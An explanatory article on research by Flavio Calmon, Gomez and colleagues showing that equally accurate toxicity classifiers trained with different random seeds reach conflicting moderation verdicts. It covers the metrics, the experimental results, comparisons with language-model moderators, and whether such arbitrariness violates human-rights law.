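# Flavio Calmon's Research on Arbitrary Decisions in Content Moderation

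## How equally accurate classifiers reach different verdicts

A toxicity classifier is a model that labels a text toxic or not toxic. Online platforms use these classifiers to help decide which posts stay up. Two classifiers can have the same design, the same training data and nearly the same accuracy, and still give opposite labels to the same post. This can happen when they are trained with different random seeds. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, and it carries no information about the post, its author or the platform's rules. For example, if a journalist quotes a threat in order to report on it, a classifier trained with seed 1 might label the post toxic, leading the platform to remove it, while one trained with seed 42 might label it not toxic and the post would stay up.

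In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) used these two seeds to illustrate predictive multiplicity, in which models with about equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same case. They then measured it in working classifiers and found that it affected about a third of test posts in one family of models. Flavio Calmon, the paper's principal investigator, is an electrical engineer at Harvard who applies information theory to machine learning. Juan Felipe Gomez works in Harvard's physics department and Lucas Monteiro Paes in its engineering school. Caio Machado has a background in law and holds posts at Oxford's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies and the University of São Paulo.

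### What a random seed changes

Engineers usually start with a general language model such as RoBERTa, already trained on a large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, on posts that people have labelled toxic or not toxic. Fine-tuning is shorter than the original training and changes the model less. The classifier computes a score for each text, and a threshold, commonly 0.5, turns the score into a label. Some tools return the score itself. Google's Perspective API, which *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used to rate model outputs, returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would find the text toxic.

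*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that after a classifier labels a post, a platform must still choose whether to allow it, flag it, remove it or send it to a human reviewer, and that reviewers are scarce. A flipped label may therefore lead the platform to remove one user's post but only delay another's.

In the classifiers that Gomez and colleagues trained, the random seed sets the order of the training data and the starting weights of the classifying layer, which produces the verdict. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights a little after each batch of posts, so a classifier trained with a different seed ends up with different weights. Its overall error rate is almost the same, but some of its errors are on different posts.

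Models disagree much more on some cases than on others. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes 100 models trained with different seeds on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. Each model also used its own random resample of the data, so more varied between models than in Gomez and colleagues' set-up. All 100 models made the same prediction for one defendant but split almost evenly on another. About 20% of predictions in the dataset were no more stable than a coin flip.

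### The idea in Calmon's earlier work

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and used it to warn against trusting any single model's explanation of the world. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019), which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2020, shifted the focus from explanations to the people who receive the predictions.

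Their smallest example has 100 data points in four groups of 25, arranged so that no straight line can separate the two classes. Four linear classifiers tie for the best possible accuracy, 75%, and each gets a different group wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and the prediction for every point depends on which of the four is chosen. More careful optimisation cannot break the tie, since all four are already optimal.

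Marx and colleagues proposed two measures. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model gives a different prediction from the baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competitor replaced the baseline. On a COMPAS dataset, with competitors limited to models within one percentage point of the best model's error rate, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight recidivism datasets, ambiguity at that margin ranged from 4% to 53%.

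These measures count labels, and labels can exaggerate a conflict. If one model gives a post a toxicity score of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51, the scores nearly coincide while the labels are opposite. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, therefore introduced a measure that works on scores:

Rashomon Capacity of x = 2^C, where C = max over P of min over q of the average of D(h(x) ‖ q)

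Here h(x) is the set of class probabilities that model h gives to case x, and P is a way of weighting the competing models. The formula finds the set of probabilities q with the smallest weighted average distance from the models' outputs. Distance is measured by D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The formula then uses the weighting that makes this spread largest. The result ranges from 1, when all models give identical scores, to the number of classes. For the pair 0.49 and 0.51, it is close to 1 when computed from the scores and exactly 2 when computed from the labels. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting both. For moderation the label arguably matters more, because a near tie in the scores doesn't help a user whose post is removed.

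*Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), which Calmon co-authored, studies a training method that deliberately adds randomness to hide whether a particular person's record was in the data. The team trained 5,000 models for each privacy level on several datasets and measured disagreement on a single case as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that give the positive label. The value is 0 when all models agree and 1 when they split evenly. For one 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour, disagreement was about 55% under weak privacy protection. Under strong protection it was 97%, with 58% of models labelling the tumour malignant and 42% benign. Stronger privacy protection can therefore make individual verdicts depend more on chance.

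In an October talk, *Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Calmon (2023) presented these papers as one line of research. The moderation study extended that research to speech.

### The Rashomon set and two measures

To measure predictive multiplicity, one first has to say which models count as equally good. Gomez and colleagues begin with a reference model, a fixed model such as one that a platform already uses. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the reference model's error:

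R(ε, h_ref) = { h in H : Err(h) ≤ (1 + ε) · Err(h_ref) }

H is the set of candidate models, Err is the share of training texts that a model mislabels, and ε sets the margin. If the reference model mislabels 10% of texts and ε is 0.1, the set contains every candidate model that mislabels at most 11%, including those that do better than the reference model.

Nobody can list this set for a large language model. Gomez and colleagues sample from it: they repeat the same fine-tuning with different seeds and discard any model whose error falls outside the margin. On the M models that remain and n texts, they compute two numbers. Arbitrariness is the share of texts on which at least two sampled models disagree:

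A = (1/n) · Σ aᵢ, where aᵢ is 1 if any two models disagree on text i, and 0 otherwise

Pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that disagree on a text, averaged over all texts:

PD = (1/n) · Σ dᵢ / (M(M − 1)), where dᵢ counts the ordered pairs of models that disagree on text i

Ordered pairs count each couple of models twice, above and below the line, so the share is the same as for ordinary pairs.

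Five models, A to E, and ten posts are enough to see how the numbers behave. Five models form ten pairs.

| Posts | Verdicts | Pairs that disagree | Models that contradict the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | unanimous | 0 of 10 | none |
| 8 | 4 to 1 | 4 of 10 | D |
| 9 | 4 to 1 | 4 of 10 | E |
| 10 | 3 to 2 | 6 of 10 | A, B and C |

Each model classifies nine of the ten posts correctly, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. The models disagree on three posts, so arbitrariness is 30%. Pairwise disagreement is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 10, or 14%. Arbitrariness counts a post the same way whether one model differs from the rest or the models split evenly, while pairwise disagreement increases as the split becomes more even.

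Adding a sixth model either leaves arbitrariness at 30% or raises it, because the original five still disagree on posts 8, 9 and 10. Average pairwise disagreement can rise or fall. If the sixth model gives the majority verdict on every post, the splits become 5 to 1, 5 to 1 and 4 to 2, and the average drops from 14% to 12%.

An arbitrariness figure therefore means little without the number of models behind it, and a sample of models can only understate the arbitrariness of the full Rashomon set. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models by ordinary methods instead of their exact search, they found an ambiguity of 10%, while the true figure was 44%. Low arbitrariness across a few random seeds is thus weak evidence that a classifier's verdicts are stable.

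### Error, bias and other kinds of disagreement

In the February 2024 preprint of the moderation paper, Gomez and colleagues use "arbitrariness" only for how "unjustified choices in model development may lead to conflicting individual-level predictions". They add that ethicists and lawyers may mean something different by the term. The narrow definition is useful because several related problems look similar to users.

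A binary classifier has only two possible outputs, so when two classifiers disagree on a labelled post, exactly one of them contradicts the label. The number of posts they disagree on therefore cannot exceed their combined number of errors. Marx and colleagues state this as a bound on discrepancy, which is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, where ε is an absolute margin. The more accurate the models are, the fewer posts any two of them can disagree on. But the bound does not limit the total conflict across many models. In the four-classifier example, the error rate is 25% and ambiguity is 100%. An error can also occur without arbitrariness. If all five models wrongly remove the same post, it adds to the error rate but leaves arbitrariness at zero. The label is usually a majority vote of human annotators, so "error" here means departing from that majority.

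A biased classifier errs consistently against a group. If it removes harmless posts in a certain dialect whichever seed its developers use, comparing seeds will not reveal the bias against people who write that way. Bias and arbitrariness overlap when unstable verdicts fall more often on one group. In one of Marx and colleagues' datasets, predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants depended on the choice of model.

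*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, offers a way to trace such outcomes to their causes. Developers make some choices intentionally, knowing their effect, and others by convention, using a model or settings because they are popular. Conventional choices tend to make different companies' systems fail on the same cases. The choice of seed fits neither group, because nobody can tell its effect until training ends.

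People disagree about toxicity too. Annotators read irony differently, and moderators apply the norms of their own communities. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, compared 13,271 predictions by a Llama language model with moderators' actual decisions. The predictions matched more closely for more experienced moderators, and for removals than for approvals. Human disagreement is therefore at least partly related to who is judging and what they are judging. Differences in experience or outlook can't explain conflicts between classifiers trained with different random seeds. Gomez and colleagues trained their classifiers only on the annotators' majority labels, and the classifiers still conflicted on some posts about which the annotators had been unanimous.

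Chatbots commonly pick their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers from run to run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports noticeably different scores from five runs of the same safety test on the same model. In contrast, a trained classifier of the kind Gomez and colleagues studied gives the same text the same label every time. Kulynych and colleagues stress that the randomness in their own models ends when training ends. A user who reposts removed text will see it removed again, so the decision will look like a settled rule. The role of the random seed can be seen only by comparing the model with others.

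### Multiplicity as an opportunity

Some researchers see a benefit in multiplicity. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that when many models are equally accurate, developers can choose a fairer or more interpretable one without losing accuracy. Black, Koepke and colleagues build on this in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, arguing that companies that use algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge these benefits in their preprint but focus on what happens when developers ignore multiplicity.

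Developers have to search for a fairer model, because changing the seed and keeping whatever comes out will produce one only by luck. But a developer who searches can pick a model that happens to pass a fairness test without being fairer in use, as Ganesh and colleagues describe. Adding a second criterion may not settle the choice either. When Marx and colleagues tried to break the tie on a COMPAS dataset by minimising the gap in accuracy between African-American defendants and others, 102 competing models were still within 1% of the best result.

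## What the experiments on toxicity classifiers found

Gomez and colleagues retrained two public toxicity classifiers many times to measure how much a classifier's decisions depend on its random seed. They first tested eight widely downloaded classifiers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and used the two that performed best as reference models.

The first reference model was trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about social groups. To produce competitors, the team fine-tuned a language model of about 355 million parameters 40 times on 4,601 ToxiGen texts, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 models whose training error was statistically indistinguishable from the reference model's, which gave a margin ε of 0.016. The second reference model was trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments from two public competitions. The team fine-tuned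 a smaller model, with about 124 million parameters, on 100,000 comments. Each run took more than three hours, so they trained only 20 models and kept 18.

Both families then classified texts from four datasets. The last two columns give arbitrariness first and pairwise disagreement second.

| Dataset | Contents | Share toxic | 35 ToxiGen models | 18 Jigsaw models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Machine-generated statements, mostly without slurs or swearing | 42.5% | 28.6% / 6.8% | 15.4% / 4.3% |
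| DynaHate | Texts designed to fool a classifier | 43.7% | 34.1% / 8.4% | 21.8% / 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | Posts labelled by whether they could offend anyone, mostly implicit | 46.8% | 35.7% / 8.7% | 24.4% / 7.2% |
| HateExplain | Posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal; the first two count as toxic | 59.4% | 31.9% / 8.0% | 29.6% / 8.5% |
| All four | | | 34.2% / 8.4% | 23.9% / 6.9% |

The choice of margin makes little difference. When the team let all 40 ToxiGen models in, arbitrariness on DynaHate rose from 34.1% to 35.1%.

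Gomez and colleagues suggest that implicit toxicity may produce more arbitrary decisions, because both model families were highly arbitrary on Social Bias Frames. The ToxiGen results fit this explanation poorly, since that dataset's toxic texts are also mostly implicit, yet both families were least arbitrary on it, including the Jigsaw models, which were not trained on it.

### What the 34% means

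The 34.2% figure includes every text on which even one of the 35 models disagreed with the others, so it is higher than the chance that a new seed would change a given verdict. If a platform replaced one of these models with another, the expected share of changed verdicts would be 8.4%, the pairwise disagreement rate.

The two figures together show how lopsided the disputes are. Texts on which all models agree add nothing to pairwise disagreement, so the whole 8.4% comes from the 34.2% of texts in dispute. Average disagreement on those texts is therefore:

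8.4 / 34.2 = 24.6%

If a share q of the models is in the minority on a text, two models picked at random disagree with a probability of about 2q(1 − q). When that probability is 0.246, q is about 0.14, which is the 86% to 14% split that Gomez and colleagues report, or about 30 against 5 among 35 models. The same calculation for the Jigsaw models gives about 15 against 3.

The split is an average that could result from quite different patterns. For example, the models might divide 18 to 17 on about 40% of the disputed texts and 34 to 1 on the rest. The verdict would then be close to a coin flip for about 14% of all texts, while nearly any seed would give the same answer on the other disputed texts. The published averages don't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

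On the 34% of texts where the models disagreed, they split on average by about six to one. Gomez and colleagues compare the models to judges who flip a coin in those cases, but fair coin flips would have produced pairwise disagreement of about 17% across all texts, twice the measured rate.

On the ToxiGen test set, more than three quarters of a typical model's errors would also remain if it were retrained with a different seed. The retrained models average 85% accuracy, so a typical model mislabels about 15% of texts. Two models disagree on 6.8% of texts, and exactly one of them is wrong each time. A typical pair therefore both mislabel about 11.6% of texts, and each model mislabels about 3.4% that the other labels correctly.

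### Differences between targeted groups

Arbitrariness varied with the group a text targeted, which the datasets record. Among the ToxiGen models, it was 35% for anti-LGBTQ texts and about 30% for misogynist and misandrist texts. The gap was wider among the Jigsaw models, where racist texts had more than twice the arbitrariness of misogynist and misandrist texts. Elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues give 38% for texts about race and slightly more than half that, 20%, for misogynist and misandrist texts, but they don't name the model family.

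These results compare texts by what they are about, because the data do not record who wrote them. They show that verdicts on some kinds of hostile speech are less stable than on others, but not whether a platform would treat LGBTQ users' own posts less consistently. The group figures also pool four datasets, so some of the gap may reflect which dataset supplied most of the texts about a group. Whether unequal rates amount to discrimination is a separate, legal question.

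### Texts on which annotators agreed

Gomez and colleagues examined whether the classifiers disagreed only on texts that people also disagree about, in which case the texts themselves could explain the disagreement. They separated texts on which all annotators agreed from those on which at least one dissented. They used ToxiGen, HateExplain and two further datasets, Measuring Hate Speech (social-media comments) and WikiDetox (Wikipedia comments).

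Models disagreed more on the texts that had divided the annotators, even though the models were trained only on the majority label. Something in the wording of these texts evidently makes them hard for both people and models. But the models also disagreed on many texts that the annotators had labeled unanimously, which the team says would be obvious to a human judge.

The word "obvious" is too strong for most of this data. ToxiGen and HateExplain have three annotators per text. If 80% of people would call a text toxic, three randomly chosen annotators will still all agree about half the time. Some texts in Measuring Hate Speech have only one annotator, so agreement on them cannot be measured. ToxiGen's annotators rated harm from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning ambiguous, and the team counted a 3 as not toxic. Three annotators who all found a text ambiguous would therefore count as agreeing that it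 was not toxic. WikiDetox offers the best evidence of consensus because it has at least eight annotators per text.

### How far the results reach

The models were often tested on unfamiliar data. The ToxiGen reference model correctly classifies 83.4% of its own test set but only 58.1% of DynaHate, where labeling every text harmless would score about 56%. No platform should rely on a classifier that performs this poorly on its posts, and instability in such a model is less surprising. But poor performance on unfamiliar data can't explain the whole result, because arbitrariness was still 28.6% on ToxiGen's own test set.

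The Jigsaw models had an arbitrariness of only 4.7% on WikiDetox and a pairwise disagreement of 1.3%, even with all 20 models included. The ToxiGen models, which were trained on different material, had an arbitrariness of 26.5% on the same dataset. Gomez and colleagues attribute the Jigsaw models' low figures to overlap with the training data, since WikiDetox is part of Jigsaw. But they trained on 100,000 comments sampled uniformly from about 2.2 million, so the sample would have included fewer than one in twenty of the WikiDetox comments. Similar language and labelling rules probably explain more of the difference than memorised comments do.

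A platform that trains on plenty of its own labelled posts may therefore see much less arbitrariness than 34%. Ordinary posts are also easier to classify than these test sets, in which 42% to 59% of texts are toxic. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged only 2.7% of 1,000 randomly chosen posts from the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. Even a low rate of arbitrariness can affect many people on a large platform, but multiplying 34% by the platform's daily posts would not reliably estimate how many verdicts depend on the random seed.

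The two families are also hard to compare. The ToxiGen family has almost twice as many models, which by itself tends to raise its arbitrariness. The gap in pairwise disagreement is small, 8.4% against 6.9%. The families differ in base model and amount of training data too, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on the remaining gap. All the texts are in English, and the models label each one only as toxic or not toxic.

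Random seeds also affect predictions on other language tasks. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 standard language tasks. They measured consistency, which for classification is one minus pairwise disagreement. Consistency was 98.1% on SST2, a test of sentiment, and 67.6% on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. The ToxiGen models' pairwise disagreement of 8.4% corresponds to a consistency of 91.6%, which is between these two figures. Tasks with larger training sets tended to have higher consistency, with a modest correlation of 0.41.

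Zhou and colleagues did not discard weak models, so some of their low scores reflect training runs that went badly. On COPA, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was almost 13 points. WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a better comparison because accuracy varied by less than 3 points. Two models still disagreed on about 21% of WiC cases.

### From classifiers to language models

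Platforms are now replacing classifiers of this kind. Perspective API, long a standard tool, will shut down after December 31, 2026, with no direct migration support, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that relies on such measuring tools. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes a shift to large language models, which follow written policy instructions to moderate each post.

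A platform that writes a prompt instead of fine-tuning a model does not choose a random seed. The company that trained the model did make random choices, but outsiders cannot repeat the training with different ones, which is the reason Gomez and colleagues gave for leaving GPT-4 out. Their experiment has no direct equivalent for the largest commercial models, so the available evidence on those models comes from other kinds of comparison.

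Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: Perspective API, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and the general-purpose models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences from templates, about 958,500 of them hateful. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, sometimes followed by a call for exclusion or harm. The team used the same phrases for every group, so they could compare how each system scored identical abuse of different targets.

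Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences attacking "woke people", OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.417 and Mistral's 0.943. The systems also differed on praise for hated groups. Positive sentences about "alt-right members" averaged 0.957 on Mistral's service and 0.000 on GPT-4o.

These gaps are much larger than those between seeds, but they arise because vendors use different training data, designs and definitions of hate speech. Some of the disagreements follow a pattern. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral's service and Perspective API appear to treat the name of a hateful group as a warning sign in itself, while OpenAI's service gives more weight to the tone of the sentence. A platform could have a reason to choose one of those approaches over the other, but it has no comparable reason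 to prefer one seed to another.

The study also did not establish that the seven systems were equally accurate, which predictive multiplicity requires. Their scores are on different scales. Mistral's service flags a sentence that scores above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags one above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both. The result may still feel just as arbitrary to users, since they rarely know which system classified their posts. Fasching says in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* that Facebook, Instagram and X do not make clear which models they use, though he thinks it "highly likely" that they use or are considering systems like these.

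The seven systems agreed most on hate speech about sexual orientation, gender and race, and least on groups defined by education, class or interests. In the 2024 results, anti-LGBTQ and racist texts were among the less stable, but the two comparisons differ. Gomez and colleagues had no categories for education or hobbies, so they could compare race and LGBTQ texts only with texts about other commonly protected groups. The template sentences were also openly hostile, and average scores for sexual orientation were already 0.82 out of 1, which leaves less room for systems to differ. Even so, sexual orientation was more stable than gender across vendors and less stable across seeds, so a group's exposure to inconsistent moderation evidently depends on what varies between the models.

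Better instructions may reduce differences between vendors. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's written policy and 4,000 real posts to newer models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma and Qwen scored 0.78 for agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was higher on other posts. For each model, 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same when the team changed how much of the policy the prompt contained.

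Where Gemma and Qwen disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. Gemma might call a post rude, for instance, while Qwen applied an exception and called it safe. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that such disagreements mostly reflect different readings of the policy and not random variation. This is plausible, although a justification that a model writes on request may not describe what produced its verdict. The two models had the same F1 score on these posts, 0.92, so accuracy still gave no reason to prefer either one. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful posts caught.)

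Models that agree with one another or give stable results can still be wrong. Chance and Chang tested four moderation models, four general-purpose models and Perspective API on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. Agreement between the systems and the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for a slur reclaimed within Black communities. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers built it to screen chatbot requests, not social-media posts.

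Models that could explain their classifications gave nearly identical explanations in three repeated runs. If such a system removes a Black user's friendly post, the cause is therefore probably a consistent error rather than chance. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved results for some models and worsened them for others.

Platforms can save money by asking a language model to judge many posts in one prompt, which avoids repeating the instructions. This practice produces the closest parallel to the seed effect. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade 2,000 comments from Measuring Hate Speech in random batches of 25, then shuffled the comments into new batches. Between 13.0% and 16.2% of the decisions changed, although the models separated harmful from harmless comments about as well as when they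 graded each comment alone. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as renaming the labels attached to comments, altered 4.4% to 6.5% of decisions.

The share of decisions that changes between two random arrangements can be compared with pairwise disagreement, and here it was higher than the 8.4% and 6.9% between seeds. On this task and one that involved grading school answers, between a quarter and a half of the items received at least one conflicting decision across six batches. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, still changed 8.4% to 14.6% of their decisions about comments when the batches changed. Xie and Alanwar did not test the largest commercial models. A platform that submits each post separately avoids this problem, but one that uses batches could remove a post because of the other comments in the same prompt.

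## Whether arbitrary moderation violates human rights

Gomez and colleagues argue that a platform infringes human rights when a random seed determines which posts it removes. They assess the harm under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty with 173 state parties. They chose it over any one country's law so that their conclusions would apply to legal debates in many countries.

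### The argument from the ICCPR

Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. It allows restrictions only if they are "provided by law" and necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee's guidance on the article adds that restrictions must be proportionate. A classifier might remove a lawful piece of journalism that it would have left up if trained with a different random seed. Gomez and colleagues doubt that such a removal can meet these conditions, since only the choice of seed accounts for it.

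Articles 2 and 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantee rights and equal protection of the law without distinction by race, sex, language, religion or similar status. Gomez and colleagues infer that a classifier discriminates if its predictive multiplicity is higher for some groups than for others.

Article 14 grants the right to a fair hearing before "a competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Gomez and colleagues read it together with Article 19 and conclude that any restriction of a fundamental right must be impartial, fair and based on rules. They also require accountability, meaning that people can understand, challenge, scrutinise and revise the system that decides. They argue that classifiers fail all these requirements, because a random seed is not a rule, it affects texts about some groups more than others, and nobody can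 tell which decisions it changed without training other models for comparison.

Gomez and colleagues illustrate the violation with a judge who flips a coin. The competing classifiers are like judges with equally good records, at least two of whom disagree in 34% of cases. They disagree by chance, not because they interpret the law differently or hold different ideologies. Gomez and colleagues hold that a coin-flip verdict violates human rights even when it is legally correct, because the fault lies in the method. This is plausible for real courts, where even a guilty defendant has grounds to object to being convicted on a coin toss.

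Gomez and colleagues compare a company's choice between equally accurate classifiers to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in ethics in which a person must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it hits one person instead of five. The company also decides who gets hurt, because each classifier makes mistakes about different people. The researchers call this an "inscrutable trolley problem" because outsiders do not know how or why companies choose.

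The comparison to the trolley problem is loose. The person at the switch knows who is on each track, and one track holds fewer people. A company choosing among equally accurate classifiers usually doesn't know whom each one would affect, and they all make about the same number of mistakes. A lottery, which Gomez and colleagues also mention, is a closer comparison.

### A coin flip or a fixed rule

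Chance affects a classifier only during training, so a deployed classifier is like a judge who picked one of several rulebooks at random on the first day and has followed it ever since. Such a judge treats similar cases the same way, and people could learn from past rulings what to expect, but nobody could tell them why the judge uses this rulebook rather than another.

Whether arbitrary moderation breaches Article 19 depends partly on what counts as a rule. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, explains that a rule restricting speech must be precise, public and transparent. The boundary that a neural network learns between toxic and harmless text is none of these. But this objection applies to every such classifier, including one that would classify text the same way with any random seed, so it doesn't depend on predictive multiplicity.

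Multiplicity weakens the platform's best defence. A platform can usually justify a removal by saying it uses the most accurate classifier available. If an equally accurate classifier would have left the post up, accuracy justifies using one of the two, but not choosing the one that removed the post.

The outcome is also far from a fair coin toss, since the models split about 86 to 14 on the average disputed text. Gomez and colleagues reply that randomness itself violates rights, whatever its extent. That argument is too broad, because the same random process produced the verdicts on the two thirds of texts where every model agreed, and those verdicts would then violate rights too.

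Gomez and colleagues count only the texts on which training runs disagree. In effect, they apply a different test, under which a verdict is arbitrary if training with another random seed would have reversed it. How the runs split then matters, because a user has a weaker complaint if only one run in 35 would have left the post up than if the runs were evenly divided.

Chance also affects outcomes in court, since many courts assign cases to judges at random and some judges are harsher than others. People generally accept this because every judge must hear both sides and give reasons that a higher court can review. When a classifier removes a post, the user may get neither reasons nor a meaningful appeal. The lack of accountability is therefore a stronger objection than the role of chance, and it would remain even if every random seed led to the same decision.

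### Whose equality is at stake

The discrimination argument rests on the different rates of arbitrariness for texts about different groups. Gomez and colleagues describe judges "flipping coins more often when it comes to speech from certain social groups". But the data do not record who wrote the texts, so they can't be used to compare how consistently the classifiers treat speakers from different groups.

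Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights promises "equal and effective protection against discrimination", and members of a group have a reason to object if a platform is worse at removing attacks on them. But arbitrariness, the share of texts on which classifiers disagree, is a poor measure of that protection. Suppose ten classifiers each review 100 attacks on group A and 100 on group B. All ten miss the same 20 attacks on group A. Each misses only five attacks on group B, but a different five each time. Arbitrariness is then zero for group A and 50% for group B, although each classifier misses four times as many attacks on group A. Testing whether protection is equal requires comparing how many attacks on each group a classifier misses.

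Gomez and colleagues are also stricter about group differences than about disagreement in general. They hold that unequal arbitrariness would amount to discrimination even if it had clear and explainable grounds. Taken literally, this would condemn almost any classifier, because two groups' rates will hardly ever be exactly equal. Some groups may attract more coded abuse, for instance, which human moderators also find difficult to judge. A usable standard would need to specify how large a gap matters and which reasons can excuse it.

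### Courts, states and companies

Article 14 is about courts and tribunals, and its right to a hearing covers criminal charges and lawsuits, not a platform's decision to remove a post. Gomez and colleagues apply the article to moderation by analogy, describing moderation models as "private proxy adjudicators" of speech, and they admit that the comparison with judges is imperfect.

The treaty also binds states, not companies. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that its principles apply to companies in other ways. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on businesses to identify, prevent and mitigate human rights abuses. Laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act impose duties on platforms directly. Di Stefano (2024), in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, notes that human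 rights law once governed only relations between states and individuals but is now relevant to those between individuals and businesses.

This reply supports a moral criticism better than a legal one. The Guiding Principles are not binding, and a company breaks a platform law only if it violates that law's terms. Gomez and colleagues write that such models would "blatantly violate" procedure and free expression, but they specify that they mean these principles as defined in their paper, and they do not predict how a court would rule.

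The treaty applies more directly when a state orders the removal. In 2022 Brazil's electoral courts gave platforms one to three hours during election periods to take down content "similar" to posts the courts had already ordered removed. Companies may need automated tools to meet such deadlines, so the state shares responsibility for those tools' decisions. However, toxicity classifiers mostly enforce companies' own rules, and much toxic speech is legal. Gomez and colleagues expect classifiers of illegal content to show multiplicity too, which is likely, but they did not test any.

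Douek shares the aim of constraining platforms but has broader doubts about using international law to guide moderation. She values human rights law because it gives critics and company staff a common vocabulary and pushes companies to explain their decisions, but she argues that it does not settle most hard cases. For example, the EU's Court of Justice has held that European law permits and may even require filters that block some content at upload, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint of speech.

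Human rights law also fits some routine moderation badly. Between April and June 2020, Facebook removed 35.7 million items for showing adult nudity. Douek points out that the law would protect most such content from state restrictions, but that platforms would change dramatically if they had to carry it. She warns that if the law leaves companies free to do what they would have done anyway, they can adopt its language and gain unearned legitimacy.

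Her point about scale is the most serious challenge to the 2024 argument. Human rights law usually considers one speaker and one statement at a time. A large platform makes so many decisions that errors are inevitable, and Douek thinks the better question is which kinds of error to risk. She cites the US Supreme Court's view that fair procedure depends on the risk of error across "the generality of cases", not on the result in one case. By that standard, two classifiers that make equally many errors of the same kinds could be equally fair, even though they wrong different people. The choice of random seed would matter only if it changed the kinds of error, which groups bear the errors, or how likely the errors are to be corrected.

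Gomez and colleagues cite Douek's *Governing Online Speech* (2021) for the claim that platforms have shifted from rules and proportionality to probability. But the article's subtitle describes a shift towards "proportionality and probability", away from an approach she calls "posts-as-trumps", in which platforms mostly left users' posts alone. Douek thus treats attention to error rates as part of weighing speech against other interests, not as a replacement for it.

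### When arbitrariness is wrong

Gomez and colleagues warn of an "algorithmic leviathan", an automated system with excessive control over people's freedoms and access to resources. They take the term from Creel and Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). But Creel and Hellman, who credit the term to Pascal König, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is usually not wrong in itself.

They reach this conclusion by considering what "arbitrary" could mean, using hiring and lending as examples. It could mean unpredictable, but people are entitled to predictability only in special cases, such as when someone has promised it or invited them to rely on it. It could mean the decision follows no rule, but an algorithm always follows one. Or it could mean the decision serves the decision-maker's aims badly. A lender with a poor screening tool loses money by rejecting good borrowers, but those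 borrowers have no right to demand that the lender pursue profit efficiently.

They hold this view despite the principle that like cases should be treated alike. A tool that applies its rule consistently already satisfies one version of that principle. If the rule treats equally qualified applicants differently, the complaint is again that the tool does its job badly.

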